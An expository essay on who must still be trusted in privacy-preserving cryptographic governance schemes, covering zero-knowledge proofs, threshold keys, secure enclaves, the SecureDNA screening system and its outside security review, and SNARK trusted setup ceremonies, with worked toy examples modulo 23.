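# Who must still be trusted in privacy-preserving cryptographic governance schemes

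## What cryptography leaves to trust

A privacy-preserving governance scheme uses cryptography to check that people follow a rule without exposing the data the rule applies to. Suppose the law forbids a chemical company to sell more than 500 kilograms of a certain solvent to any one buyer in a month. The company's sales ledger would give the regulator evidence of compliance, but it also shows who the customers are and what they pay, and the company would rather not have a copy on a government server. Modern cryptography lets the company keep the ledger and instead send the regulator a small file that it could not feasibly have produced if any buyer in the ledger had gone over the limit.

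*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira et al., 2025) works through an example in which a bank proves to an auditor that its credit-risk scores came from the approved model while keeping the model secret. The paper acknowledges that this shifts trust from the bank's honesty to other people and things rather than eliminating it. Judging such a scheme mostly means identifying who and what must still be trusted, which starts with knowing what each tool guarantees.

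### The tools and their guarantees

Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without the right key, but whoever has the key can read all of it. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect messages and stored files this way, and they also let a browser check a website's identity. In *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Segal (2026) credits them with making the internet work.

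Digital signatures verify identity. The signer uses a secret key, anyone can check the result with a matching public key, and a valid signature guarantees that someone holding the secret key signed exactly this message. If every buyer signs for every delivery, the company cannot alter the record of a sale afterwards, but it can still leave a sale out if the buyer keeps quiet.

A commitment is a digital version of a sealed envelope. The company mixes its ledger with random data, computes a short fingerprint of the result and publishes the fingerprint. This guarantees that outsiders learn nothing until the company opens the envelope, and that the company cannot swap the contents in the meantime. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report from the US standards agency, uses sealed-bid auctions to show how these guarantees can fall short of what people need. Some commitments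 provide both guarantees, yet a rival who sees yours can make another that holds a related bid, say one dollar higher, and open it after you open yours.

Secret sharing splits a secret among n holders so that any t of them can rebuild it and fewer than t learn nothing about it. In a threshold scheme, the holders use a shared key together without ever assembling it. NIST describes the aim as spreading trust across operators so that none of them is a critical point of failure, and it has asked cryptographers for designs in its first call for threshold schemes. The solvent company might deposit an encrypted copy of its ledger and split the key between a court, the regulator and an outside auditor, who would open the ledger only after an accident.

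A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A programmer first rewrites the rule as an arithmetic circuit C, a long sequence of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. The circuit takes a public input x (here the limit and the commitment to the ledger) and a secret input w (the ledger itself), and gives a public output y ("within the limit"). The company then proves that it knows some w for which C(x, w) = y. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) states that the verifier learns nothing about the hidden data beyond what the claim itself reveals. However, a regulator who may demand a proof at 500 kilograms, then at 400, then at 300, will learn from the claims alone roughly how much the largest buyer took.

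A SNARK is a short, quickly checked proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, and it is often zero-knowledge. In tests by Scaramuzza and colleagues, a proof about a small credit-scoring network of about 7,800 parameters took about 0.7 seconds to make and 0.15 seconds to check, and filled 21 kilobytes. But in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026), Bicakci judged that proofs for language models with tens of billions of parameters still required far too much computation, and used hardware instead.

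The hardware is the secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a part of a processor meant to protect code and data from the machine's own operator. The term here includes confidential virtual machines. The company could run an approved checking program in an enclave on its own server, where the program would read the ledger and output only a yes or no. The off-site regulator relies on remote attestation, a signed statement about what code the enclave is running. The regulator checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker, that the code's fingerprint matches the approved version, and that the statement contains a fresh number the regulator has just sent, so that nobody can replay an old statement. If the hardware is secure, this guarantees that the approved program was running. Bicakci cautions that attestation is not evidence that the program reached a good decision.

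All these guarantees also assume that the mathematics holds. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and as Segal points out, much of the alarm that followed went beyond their warnings. Still, anyone building a scheme to last should plan for replacing its algorithms.

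### Four kinds of trusted party

A trusted party is a person, organisation or device whose failure or dishonesty can break one of the scheme's guarantees. A party can be trusted in this sense without being trustworthy. Trusted parties come in four kinds.

Users of many of the most efficient SNARKs must trust whoever generates the public parameters. These are computed from a secret number, usually written τ (tau), and anyone who knows τ can prove false statements. If the solvent company knew it, the company could sell ten tonnes to one buyer and still submit a valid proof. Wang, Cohney and Bonneau note in *SoK*, their survey of how people generate these parameters, that one organisation could do the job and promise to delete τ, but that nobody can in general prove a deletion because digital data is so easy to copy. Many people can instead create the parameters together in a trusted setup ceremony,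 which is designed so that no one learns τ. Some proof systems, called transparent, need no such secret, but their proofs are larger or slower to make or check.

Privacy-preserving governance schemes still require trust in the people who hold keys. In the example, the obvious key holders are the court, the regulator and the auditor, who hold shares of a decryption key. The buyers are easier to overlook, but they sign the receipts from which the ledger is built, and a buyer who wants a tonne of solvent has a strong incentive to sign for only half of it. Even a flawless proof about the ledger can mislead if those receipts are false.

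Schemes that use secure enclaves require trust in the chip maker, which could use its attestation key to sign for a false enclave. Anyone who copied the key could do the same. Proofs that use no enclave also depend on trusted machines. Scaramuzza and colleagues assume that the proving software and the computer that runs their scripts can be trusted, and their design does not cover attacks on either. They also describe a gap that proofs alone cannot close. A bank could prove something about the model it committed to but secretly run a different one for its customers. They cite Volkswagen as a precedent, because its cars carried software that behaved differently during an emissions test. One remedy they suggest is remote attestation of the live service, which closes the gap but requires trust in a chip maker.

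Someone must also decide what is forbidden. A solvent, for example, is controlled because an official put it on a list. If the rule also bars sales to certain people, someone keeps a list of them too. Whoever decides what goes on or comes off such a list is its curator. Cryptography can show that a company checked every order against the same list as everyone else, but it can't show whether an entry belongs on that list. If the list is secret, outsiders can't easily question its entries either.

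People disagree about how hard designers should try to remove the trust that remains. The essay *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* argues that a trusted party's unreliability comes to dominate the risks and costs to a protocol's users, and gives the authorities that certify websites as an example. It also grants that firms such as Visa, which let strangers deal with one another, are valuable. Arbitrum's *Trust-efficient design*, written for people who build blockchain systems, treats each trust assumption as a drawback that may be worth accepting if it brings enough benefit, provided the designers are open about it. The second view is more useful for governance, since a scheme that enforces a public rule will always have a curator.

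### How a trusted party fails

A trusted party leaks when its secret reaches someone else. This can happen without dishonesty. NIST describes chips whose keys can be inferred from the time a calculation takes or the power it draws. A party lies when it uses its position to assert something false, like the buyer with the half-tonne receipt. It may also refuse to act or disappear, often for ordinary reasons. NIST's Vassilev, quoted in Security Magazine in 2020, said that a person with sole authority can get corrupted, but can also get sick or go on vacation.

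The remaining failure is capture, in which a person or group other than the one the party is meant to serve gains control of it through appointment, money, law or dependence. A captured party may still follow the protocol exactly. For example, the holders of the ledger key can guard their shares, answer every request on time, and open whichever ledgers a new minister wants to read. Whoever controls the party can also order a leak, a lie or a refusal.

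These failures differ in how soon anyone notices them. A refusal is obvious at once because the ledger stays closed. A lie can be detected only if someone has a second record to compare. A leak usually leaves no trace because the thief takes only a copy. A proof forged with a stolen τ passes the same check as an honest one, and the regulator cannot spot the missing tonnes because the zero-knowledge design keeps the ledger hidden. NIST points out that a system cannot react to a break-in it does not detect, which is a reason to take some precautions on a schedule, such as replacing key shares even when nobody suspects theft.

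They also differ in timing, because broken secrecy exposes past data and broken correctness affects later claims. Once a decryption key leaks, all recorded data encrypted under it becomes readable, and nothing can reverse that. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. By contrast, someone who obtains τ or a signing key can get false claims accepted only until the parameters or key are replaced, and claims the regulator accepted before the leak remain good. In practice nobody knows when the leak happened, so every claim accepted since the secret was last known to be safe is in doubt. A forger may also back-date claims unless the regulator logged each one as it came in.

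The distinction between proving correctness and keeping data private affects which tools are acceptable. In an example from Scaramuzza and colleagues, a bank uses a proof system that a large quantum computer would break, and accepts this because the audit will matter for only five to ten years. That risk is reasonable for a proof of correctness, but not for an encrypted customer list that has to stay private for thirty years.

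### How many have to behave

In an essay reposted on HackerNoon as *Do Trust Models Deserve Their Title*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, sorts trust by how many people in a group must behave as expected and how large the group is. The table adapts his levels. Its last column gives the smallest breaking coalition, which is the fewest independent parties who can break a given guarantee by acting together.

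| Who must behave | Everyday example | Smallest breaking coalition |
|---|---|---|
| One party | A neighbour keeps your only spare key | 1 |
| All of n | Every guest must keep quiet about a surprise party | 1, and any guest will do |
| t of n | A club's bank pays out when two of its three treasurers sign | 2 to steal the money, 2 to freeze it |
| At least one honest among n | A street full of people sees smoke, and one call brings the fire brigade | All n |
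| None | You count your own change | No coalition of others can do it |

In the "all of n" row, each added person is one more who can break the scheme, but designers can end up there by accident because adding people feels safer. Buterin calls this arrangement "dystopian" and argues that needing one honest party among many is much closer to needing nobody than to needing a majority. That holds well for parameter ceremonies, where one participant who actually destroys their piece of the secret protects everyone permanently. It holds less well where the honest party has to look for fraud, which takes effort and, as Buterin concedes, a little altruism. The bottom row is also rarer than it looks, because people who check a proof themselves generally use software that others wrote and rely on a few careful readers having caught its bugs.

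The same arrangement can require different trust assumptions for different guarantees. NIST gives the example of a signing key split among three holders, all of whom must take part in signing. The key stays secret as long as one holder is honest, but any holder can stop signing by not taking part. Whether one dishonest holder can spoil a signature unnoticed depends on whether whoever combines the pieces checks the result. Describing a key as "split three ways" is therefore of little use unless the designer also states how many holders it would take to break each guarantee.

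The counts also hold only if the parties are independent. In one of the Arbitrum examples, at least seven members of a ten-member committee must be honest, so four dishonest members can break the guarantee. If four members work for the same foundation, that foundation could break it alone.

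## Listing who must be trusted: the DNA screening system SecureDNA

Biologists order custom DNA from companies that make it. Most orders are harmless, but the same machines could make the genes of a dangerous virus, so a responsible company checks each order against a list of hazards. Customers want to keep their orders private because they can be trade secrets, and publishing the list could help the people it is meant to stop. SecureDNA, a free service that the Swiss-based SecureDNA Foundation launched in late 2022, checks orders without revealing them to its servers or revealing the list to customers. It is a good example for learning how to list trusted parties because its designers have published how it should work and outside researchers have examined the code.

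### From guarantees to coalitions

The list starts from the guarantees, because a party matters only through the promises it can break. Each guarantee should be a sentence that could turn out to be false. "The system is private" is too vague to test, while "only the customer and the company making the DNA can read an order" identifies whom to worry about, namely everyone else. For each guarantee, the designer or reviewer then answers five questions:

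1. Who could break it alone?
2. Who could break it by working with others?
3. Would anyone notice?
4. Could anyone undo the damage?
5. Who can replace the responsible party, or compel it to act?

Listing the parties who could break a guarantee lets us find the smallest breaking coalition. A group S is a breaking coalition if its members, pooling everything they know and control, can make the guarantee false while everyone else follows the rules. The inventory records the minimum |S| over all such groups, where |S| counts independent members. Adding a member never weakens a coalition, so the inventory can omit any coalition that would still succeed without one of its members.

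The minimum is taken over every possible way to break the scheme, which people often forget when the scheme uses a threshold. If three of five directors must turn their keys to open a vault, the minimum is at most 3, but it is 1 if the locksmith kept a master key. The inventory should also record who is in each coalition, since a careless clerk and a closely supervised court each count as one party.

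### How SecureDNA checks an order without reading it

SecureDNA's software runs on the computer of the provider, meaning the company or benchtop machine that makes the DNA. It cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, and the system must check whether any piece matches one on the list. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, build up to their design from simpler ones that fail. In one, the provider turns each piece into a fingerprint with a public formula and sends the fingerprints to the database. But the pieces are so short that either side could fingerprint every possible piece and look up the other's data. Mixing a secret key into the formula stops outsiders from doing this, but the provider and the database can still do it to each other if both know the key.

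The designers therefore give the key to a separate keyserver, which computes fingerprints without seeing what it is fingerprinting. Cryptographers call the trick blinding. Let M(s) be the public fingerprint of a piece s. It belongs to a group with a prime number p of elements, in which raising to a power is easy but recovering the exponent is infeasible. If the key is k, the provider needs M(s)^k, and gets it in three steps:

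1. The provider picks a random number β and sends the keyserver M(s)^β.
2. The keyserver raises this to the power k and returns M(s)^(βk).
3. The provider raises the result to the power β⁻¹, the number whose product with β leaves remainder 1 on division by p. The blinding cancels and leaves M(s)^k.

For example, take multiplication modulo 23 and the group of 11 elements made up of the powers of 3, with M(s) = 3, k = 5 and β = 4. The provider sends 3⁴ = 81, which is 12 modulo 23. The keyserver returns 12⁵, which is 18 modulo 23. Since 4 × 3 = 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, the provider cubes 18 and gets 13, which equals 3⁵ modulo 23. The keyserver received only 12, and every fingerprint in the group except 1 would have produced 12 for some β.

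The database contains only keyed fingerprints, M(d)^k for each piece d on the list. It compares them with the provider's M(s)^k and reports any match. Whoever runs the database can see the order's length and which entries it matched, and may see whether it shares pieces with other orders. Without the key, the fingerprints do not reveal the DNA behind them.

Baum and colleagues warn that a single keyserver, if corrupt, could use k to fingerprint every possible piece and so uncover both the orders and the list, and that if it went offline, DNA synthesis would stop worldwide. Their design therefore splits k among several keyservers. In their example, any three of five are enough. Each applies its share to the blinded value, and the provider combines the three results into M(s)^(βk) without anyone assembling k. This is called a distributed oblivious pseudorandom function. It is distributed because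 several servers share the key, oblivious because the input and output are hidden from them, and pseudorandom because the output looks random to anyone without k.

A keyserver could also sabotage the screening by returning wrong answers that make a dangerous piece look harmless. To detect this, SecureDNA now uses a check from Baum, Berlips and colleagues, in *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, a paper by many of the same people. Providers start with a public pair of values, g and g^k. For each batch, the provider raises both to the same random power to get a new pair, h and h^k, then adds one extra input so that all the inputs multiply to h. The correct answers must then multiply to h^k, which the provider already knows. To avoid detection, a cheating server would need its errors to cancel once the provider removes the blinding, but it does not know the blinding numbers.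 If the product is wrong, the provider tests each server separately and reruns the batch without the cheating server. In a test with five servers and 20,000 inputs, the whole run took about 1.4 seconds with or without the check.

### Nine roles, four goals

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, the outside review that Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, divides the system into nine roles. A customer sends an order to a provider. A curator fills a plaintext database of hazards, from which the system produces the keyed database that providers query. The keyservers, which count as one role, hold the shares of the key. A biosafety officer can grant an exemption, a signed token that lets a qualified researcher order something on the list, and an authentication service checks the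 one-time passcode that must accompany the token. The ninth role is the administrator, the SecureDNA Foundation.

It is hard to identify who fills these roles. In a footnote to the design paper, Baum and colleagues call the curator an abstract entity rather than an organisation, and they write that "By design, no one" knows the plaintext list. But an appendix describes SecureDNA staff who watch for newly reported threats and add them. The inventory should list these staff because they, unlike an abstract entity, can be bribed or served with a court order. Sherman and colleagues describe the keyservers as a network of independent authorities, but in the design paper's speed tests SecureDNA itself operated the keyservers and the database. A cautious reviewer would count them as one party until someone can name separate operators.

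Sherman and colleagues also had to work out the system's goals, because none of its documents stated them precisely. They identified four: the list stays secret from everyone but the curator; each order stays secret from everyone but the customer and the provider; the provider gets a valid answer about whether an order matches the list; and the provider can tell whether a customer's exemption covers the order. Availability is worth adding as a fifth goal, because a screening system that stops will either halt legitimate research or tempt providers to ship orders unscreened.

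The table gives answers to the first four questions of the inventory, based on the design paper's 3-of-5 split and the assumption that separate organisations run the keyservers and the database. The entries for the foundation describe the version of SecureDNA that Sherman and colleagues reviewed.

| Guarantee | Who could break it alone | Who could break it together | Would anyone notice? | Could anyone undo it? |
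|---|---|---|---|---|
| The list stays secret | Curation staff; the foundation | Three keyserver operators with a copy of the keyed database | Perhaps, if someone makes unusually many queries; a copied key leaves no trace | No, though a new key protects later entries |
| Orders stay secret | The provider, which has to read them; the foundation, if it keeps the key and sees the database's traffic | Three keyserver operators and the database operator | Probably not | No |
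| The provider gets a valid answer | The database operator; curation staff, by omitting an entry; the foundation, through its software | Keyservers cannot do it unnoticed while the provider runs the check | A false "no match" looks like any other clearance | The provider can screen again, but cannot unship DNA |
| Only authorised customers get exemptions | A biosafety officer; the authority above that officer; the database operator; the foundation | Someone with a stolen token and the authentication service | Often, because the system emails the research group's leader, the biosafety authority and the institution's lawyers | The foundation can revoke credentials, but not recall DNA |
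| The service stays available | The database operator; the foundation | Any three keyserver operators | At once | Yes, by replacing servers |

The smallest breaking coalition is 1 in every row, because parties other than the keyserver operators can get around the key split. The split still helps protect orders from the operators themselves. They see only blinded values, so even three of them, who together control the whole key, learn nothing about orders from their own traffic. They would also need the database's records of M(s)^k, which makes a coalition of four.

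As with any leaked decryption key, replacing the key does not protect traffic recorded under the old one. Sherman and colleagues note that the scheme would not withstand a large quantum computer, and the developers doubted that any quantum-resistant replacement would be fast and compact enough. Baum and colleagues suggest storing the fingerprints of past orders and leaving each retired key with trusted parties, who could release it after a catastrophe so that investigators could search those orders. That might help catch a culprit, but it would add another group of key holders to the list of those who must be trusted, and they could expose old orders for as long as the records existed.

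The fifth question concerns parties rather than guarantees. The foundation can replace a keyserver, revoke a provider's credentials or change the key. A biosafety officer answers to an employer and to the authority that issued the officer's certificate. The design gives the other parties no way to replace the foundation. Swiss courts have the clearest power to compel it. Funders could also put pressure on it. The project took no government funding, to stay internationally neutral. Its backers included the Open Philanthropy Project and an anonymous philanthropist from mainland China.

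An inventory should also include the limits of the scheme. SecureDNA does not guarantee that nobody makes dangerous DNA without permission, which is what the public mostly wants. Its answer is binding on a benchtop machine that enforces it but only advisory for a commercial provider, and no screening software can stop a provider from ignoring it.

### What the outside researchers found

The published descriptions of SecureDNA were too incomplete to analyse, so Sherman and colleagues read version 1.0.8 of the source code, about 64,000 lines, and recorded the network traffic of a copy they ran themselves. They used this to build formal models, which specify exactly who sends what to whom and in what order. They then ran the models through the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, a program that searches for every essentially different way a run can unfold when an attacker controls the whole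 network but cannot break the cryptography. A goal holds in the model if the search finishes and no run violates it, and fails if any run does.

Such a search tests the logic of the messages and would miss an ordinary programming bug. The researchers also did not examine the biology, the underlying cryptography or the foundation's private monitoring, so their results cover only part of what the table depends on.

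Orders stayed secret in every model, even one without TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, but the login protocol had a flaw. SecureDNA's developers had written it themselves, and it was meant to let providers and servers prove their identities to each other. The provider could verify which server it had reached, but the server could not be sure who was on the other end. The provider's signed reply left out details that would have tied it to one connection, so a signature made in one connection could be accepted in another. In 1995, Lowe found the same kind of flaw in a well-known protocol that had been public for 17 years.

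This mattered because the servers cap how many pieces each provider may check in 24 hours. The cap is there because someone who submitted enough guesses could gradually learn the list without the key. The flaw let a corrupt keyserver or database pose as an honest provider that had connected to it and use up that provider's allowance. The researchers showed that this worked on their own copy, but they rated the risk low. An attacker would first have to compromise a server or the certificates that identify servers, the extra queries would eventually stand out, and the system already trusted its servers so much that a corrupt one could do harm in simpler ways.

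The repair took about five lines of code. Each side now includes the other's credentials and a value unique to the connection in what it signs, and the analyser found no violation in the corrected protocol. SecureDNA adopted it in version 1.1.0. Sherman and colleagues had also found that the database's answers were not tied to the provider's queries. The software's connection settings kept anyone from exploiting this, though a future change to them might allow it. Version 1.1.0 adds an optional mode in which the database signs its answer together with a fingerprint of the query. The researchers have not studied this mode but think it could close the gap. The signed answer also gives a provider evidence that it screened an order, which could matter if someone later misuses the DNA.

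The developers replied that their main defence against excessive querying was monitoring. Automatic alerts flag unusual behaviour, staff step in, and the foundation can revoke the credentials of anyone who misbehaves. They said this monitoring would have identified the offending server. Sherman and colleagues could not test the claim because the monitoring code is unpublished, and they write that the design paper never mentions the strategy. That is a little harsh, since a caption in the paper's supplement states that the system records matches for each certificate and can look for suspicious patterns, though it does not specify who monitors them or how they respond.

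Private monitoring may well work, and there are reasons not to tell attackers exactly what triggers an alarm. But the people who monitor the system must also be trusted, because the secrecy of the list depends partly on their attention and outsiders cannot check whether anyone still reads the alerts. Sherman and colleagues point out that such monitoring is expensive and hard to keep up for years. An independent auditor could inspect the code and the staffing in confidence, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditor instead of the foundation's word alone.

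### The authority behind the split key

Sherman and colleagues call the foundation the "singular root of trust". It generates the key, issues the three root certificates from which providers, servers and exemption-granting officers get their credentials, and releases the software that providers run. Each of these powers offers a way around the keyservers. Whoever controls the root certificate for servers can make an impostor server look genuine, and whoever controls the one for exemptions can issue a biosafety officer's credentials. A software update could copy orders before they are blinded.

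In the 2024 design paper, Baum and colleagues describe a computer that picks the key k, splits it and deletes the original. They write that in the release version the keyservers will instead create their shares jointly, so that k never appears on any machine. When Sherman and colleagues reviewed the system, it still generated the key centrally, and the developers said that a future update would change this. Until then, everyone has to trust that no copy of k survived, which nobody can prove, as with the secret τ behind a SNARK's parameters.

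The design paper also includes a promise to refresh the shares regularly, so that a thief could not collect them one server at a time, but the developers had not built this either. They told the researchers that they could instead quickly generate a new key and rebuild the keyed database. This would make old shares useless against the new database, but with central generation, one machine would briefly hold the whole secret each time.

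The mathematical proofs do not cover how the key is generated. In the paper on cheating keyservers, Baum and colleagues assume that key generation is honest and that fewer than half of the servers are corrupt, and their experiments skip key generation. Even the check for wrong answers depends on g^k, a value produced during key generation. The check can confirm that the servers applied the right key, but not that nobody else has it.

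Splitting a key among several organisations therefore does not limit the power of the organisation that created it. Generating the key jointly is the obvious next repair and would remove one of the foundation's powers, but the foundation would still control the certificates and the software. Several organisations could share the root certificates in the same way that keyservers share k. The developers seem to have had something like this in mind, since they told Sherman and colleagues that they rejected the standard certificate format partly because it does not support roots with a threshold. Control of the software is harder to share. The code of the program that providers run is public, so a provider can compile it instead of installing the foundation's version. The provider would then depend on someone outside the foundation having read the code carefully, and Sherman and colleagues knew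 of only one earlier security analysis of the system beyond the designers' own cryptographic papers, a student course project from 2022.

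## Running and checking a trusted setup ceremony

SecureDNA's users have to trust that nobody kept a copy of a key that one computer generated. SNARK users have the same worry about the secret τ, and the usual safeguard is a trusted setup ceremony, in which many people take turns building the parameters. Each participant mixes in a secret number and then destroys it, so recovering τ would require every one of those numbers. The best-known failures came from procedural errors rather than collusion among participants. One ceremony published more than it should have, and two projects left out half of the procedure.

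### Why some proofs need a secret number

To prove a computation, SNARK software turns it into a claim about polynomials, for instance that two very long ones are equal. Comparing them term by term would take about as long as redoing the computation. Comparing their values at one random point is far quicker and almost as reliable, because two different polynomials of degree d agree at d points at most. Real systems calculate modulo a prime of about 77 digits, so a false claim about polynomials with a million terms has practically no chance of passing.

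The test fails if the prover knows the point beforehand, since it can then choose different polynomials that agree there. Transparent systems prevent this by deriving the point from a hash of what the prover has already committed to. Systems that need a ceremony fix one secret point τ for everyone. Their parameters are a list of group elements called powers of tau: g^τ, g^(τ²), g^(τ³) and so on. With this list, a prover can compute g^(p(τ)) for a polynomial p without learning τ.

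Wang and colleagues explain that two group elements whose relation nobody knows can be generated without a secret, by hashing two public phrases. Powers of tau are harder to generate because they must have an exact relation to one another, and nobody knows how to produce them without using τ or pieces of it.

### A ceremony modulo 23

This example again uses multiplication modulo 23, but with 2 as the generator. Since 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, exponents work modulo 11. The solvent company, its outside auditor and the regulator hold a ceremony to produce two powers of tau, starting from τ = 1, which everyone knows. Each contributor picks a secret r, raises the first published value to the power r and the second to the power r², and passes the results on.

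| Contributor | Secret r | Running τ (nobody sees it) | First value, 2^τ | Second value, 2^(τ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Company | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Auditor | 5 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| Regulator | 7 | 6 | 18 | 8 |

The final secret τ is 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, which is 6 modulo 11. If the company and the auditor pool their numbers, they know that τ was 4 before the regulator's turn, but to find its final value they must solve 16^r = 18 for r. They can do this quickly here because there are only eleven candidates, but it is infeasible in the groups that real ceremonies use. Once the regulator has destroyed the 7, the other two therefore can't recover τ, even if they were honest during the ceremony and later decide to cheat.

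Now suppose the company uses these parameters to commit to the polynomial p(x) = x² + 1. It multiplies the second published value by 2 and gets 8 × 2 = 16, which is 2^p(6), since p(6) = 37 = 4 modulo 11. (The auditor also published a 16, but that is a coincidence of small numbers.) The regulator asks for the value at x = 2, which is 5. To prove it, the company divides p(x) − 5 by x − 2. This works out exactly, with quotient q(x) = x + 2, and the company sends 2^q(6) = 18 × 2² = 3 modulo 23. The regulator has to check that

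p(τ) − 5 = q(τ) · (τ − 2) modulo 11,

and with τ = 6 both sides are 10.

If the company claims a false value such as 9, p(x) − 9 leaves a remainder when divided by x − 2, so no polynomial can serve as the quotient. But a company that knows τ = 6 needs only a number that satisfies the equation at that point. It divides 4 − 9 by 6 − 2 to get 7 modulo 11, and sends 2⁷ = 13. The check passes because 4 − 9 = 7 · (6 − 2) modulo 11. If the value at 2 were the number of drums of solvent left in the warehouse, the company would have passed the check while overstating its stock by four drums.

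The regulator doesn't know τ either, so real systems use pairings, which are functions on certain elliptic-curve groups for which e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). A pairing lets the verifier multiply two hidden exponents once, which is enough to check the equation using only the published values. This commitment scheme is called KZG, after its inventors, and many SNARKs use it.

### Proving each contribution

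The last contributor could also cheat by ignoring the earlier contributions. Suppose the regulator discards the 16 and 9 it received, picks its own secret, 6, and publishes 2⁶ = 18 and 2³⁶ = 8. The result looks exactly like the honest one, but the regulator knows τ. *Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lists three checks that rule out this and two other tricks.

The first is a proof that the contributor knows the number linking the new value to the old one. A common method, the Schnorr proof, works as follows for the honest regulator, who has to show that it knows r in 16^r = 18 without revealing r = 7:

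1. It picks a random k, say 2, and publishes 16² = 3 modulo 23.
2. It hashes the public data so far to get a challenge c, say 5.
3. It publishes s = k + c·r = 2 + 35 = 37, which is 4 modulo 11.
4. Anyone can check that 16^s equals 3 × 18^c. Both are 9.

The random k masks r, so s reveals nothing about r. A regulator that made up its own τ = 6 could not produce s, because it would need r, which is 6 divided by 4, and it does not know that τ was 4 before its turn.

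The second check is that the exponents in the new values are powers of a single number. Here the first exponent is 6 and the second is 3, which passes because 6² = 36 = 3 modulo 11. A verifier can use pairings to check this without knowing the exponents. The third check rejects a contribution of zero, which would erase everyone else's contributions and set τ to 0, a value everyone would know.

A public transcript records the string after each turn and the contributor's proof. Anyone who downloads it can confirm that each string was derived from the one before and that whoever made each contribution knew its secret number. The transcript can't show that anyone destroyed their number or that the contributors were different people.

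### The random beacon

The last contributor can still try many values of r and keep the one that gives parameters it likes, for instance a string that begins with a particular digit. This does not reveal τ, but it means τ is no longer perfectly random. In 2017 Bowe, Gabizon and Miers proposed finishing each phase with a contribution from a random beacon, a public source of numbers that nobody can predict before a set time. Earlier protocols, which had no beacon, required contributors to commit to their numbers in advance and stay online to the end. For its beacon, the cryptocurrency Zcash chose a future Bitcoin block and applied the hash function SHA-256 to the block's hash 2⁴² times, over four trillion (Bottinelli, 2020, *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation*). The long calculation makes it hard for a Bitcoin miner to try out blocks until one gives a convenient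 result.

A beacon can't keep the secret hidden if all the participants collude. The beacon's number is public, so participants who had pooled their own numbers could multiply it in and learn the final secret. In the toy example, a beacon value of 4 turns τ = 6 into 24 = 2, and anyone who knew τ was 6 can compute the new value. Wang and colleagues write that a secure beacon keeps the protocol secure even if every participant is malicious, but that can't be true of the secret.

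Later work found that ceremonies can do without beacons. *Snarky Ceremonies*, by Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, examines Groth16, which has the smallest proofs of any widely used SNARK. It proves that the last contributor may keep the parameters from being perfectly random but can't use that influence to forge proofs, provided that at least one contributor was honest in each phase. The proof assumes an idealised attacker who can only make new group elements by combining ones already seen. It also covers past ceremonies that used a dubious beacon, because one can treat the beacon as another malicious participant. Avoiding beacons is useful because good ones are hard to obtain. Miners can bias a beacon based on block hashes, and some of the better designs need special hardware or a setup ceremony of their own.

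### The second phase of Groth16

Powers of tau work for any computation up to a size limit. Groth16 also needs parameters specific to each circuit, so every new rule requires its own second phase.

The coordinator starts it with a calculation that needs no secrets. Bottinelli's example reduces the circuit to the polynomial 3x + 1. From the published value 18, anyone can compute 18³ × 2 = 3 modulo 23, which is 2^(3·6+1), without knowing the 6. In the real scheme every wire i of the circuit has three polynomials, u, v and w, and the first phase includes two further secrets, α and β. For each wire that carries private data the coordinator computes an element whose exponent is

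K_i = (β·u_i(τ) + α·v_i(τ) + w_i(τ)) / δ,

where δ is a new secret that starts at 1. As Bingol, in *Multi-party Setup Ceremony for Generating Tokamak zk-SNARK Parameters*, sets out, contributors then take turns to hide δ. A contributor with secret number d multiplies δ by d and divides every K_i by d. In the toy example the exponent 3·6 + 1 is 8 modulo 11. A contribution of d = 2 changes δ from 1 to 2 and the 8 to 4. The product of the two is still 8, and a verifier can confirm that with a pairing.

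Dividing by δ marks the elements that belong to private data. The verifier itself calculates the public part of the statement. The prover can't divide by δ, so it can't mix extra public terms in with the private ones.

Someone who knows the secrets of either phase can forge proofs, so the smallest coalition that can break the setup is the smaller of the two groups of contributors. Many projects reuse the first phase from Perpetual Powers of Tau, a long-running public ceremony. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, the cryptocurrency exchange DeGate built on that ceremony's 71st contribution, but its own second phase had five contributors. Those five could forge proofs for DeGate if they all kept their secret numbers, however many people contributed to the first phase.

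### Three real ceremonies

Zcash held what was perhaps the first such ceremony in 2016, for a version of its software called Sprout. Anyone who knew the secret could have created unlimited coins. Wang and colleagues report that the six participants included academics, members of the founding team, Edward Snowden, and Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who was openly critical of the project. The secret numbers stayed on computers that were never connected to a network. A second, connected laptop burned the messages onto discs so the isolated computers could exchange them, and the participants physically destroyed the computers afterwards.

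These precautions were impressive, but the protocol was awkward because the coordinator had to know all six participants in advance, which fed rumours of a conspiracy, and any one of them could have stopped the ceremony by leaving. For its next version, Sapling, Zcash used the two-phase protocol of Bowe and colleagues, in which participants take a turn and leave. The first phase drew 87 contributions, each taking about two and a half hours, and the second drew 91, each taking about 40 minutes. Two participants generated their randomness aboard an aeroplane, using a Geiger counter and material from Chernobyl. Participants put their results on public servers and recorded the links on GitHub.

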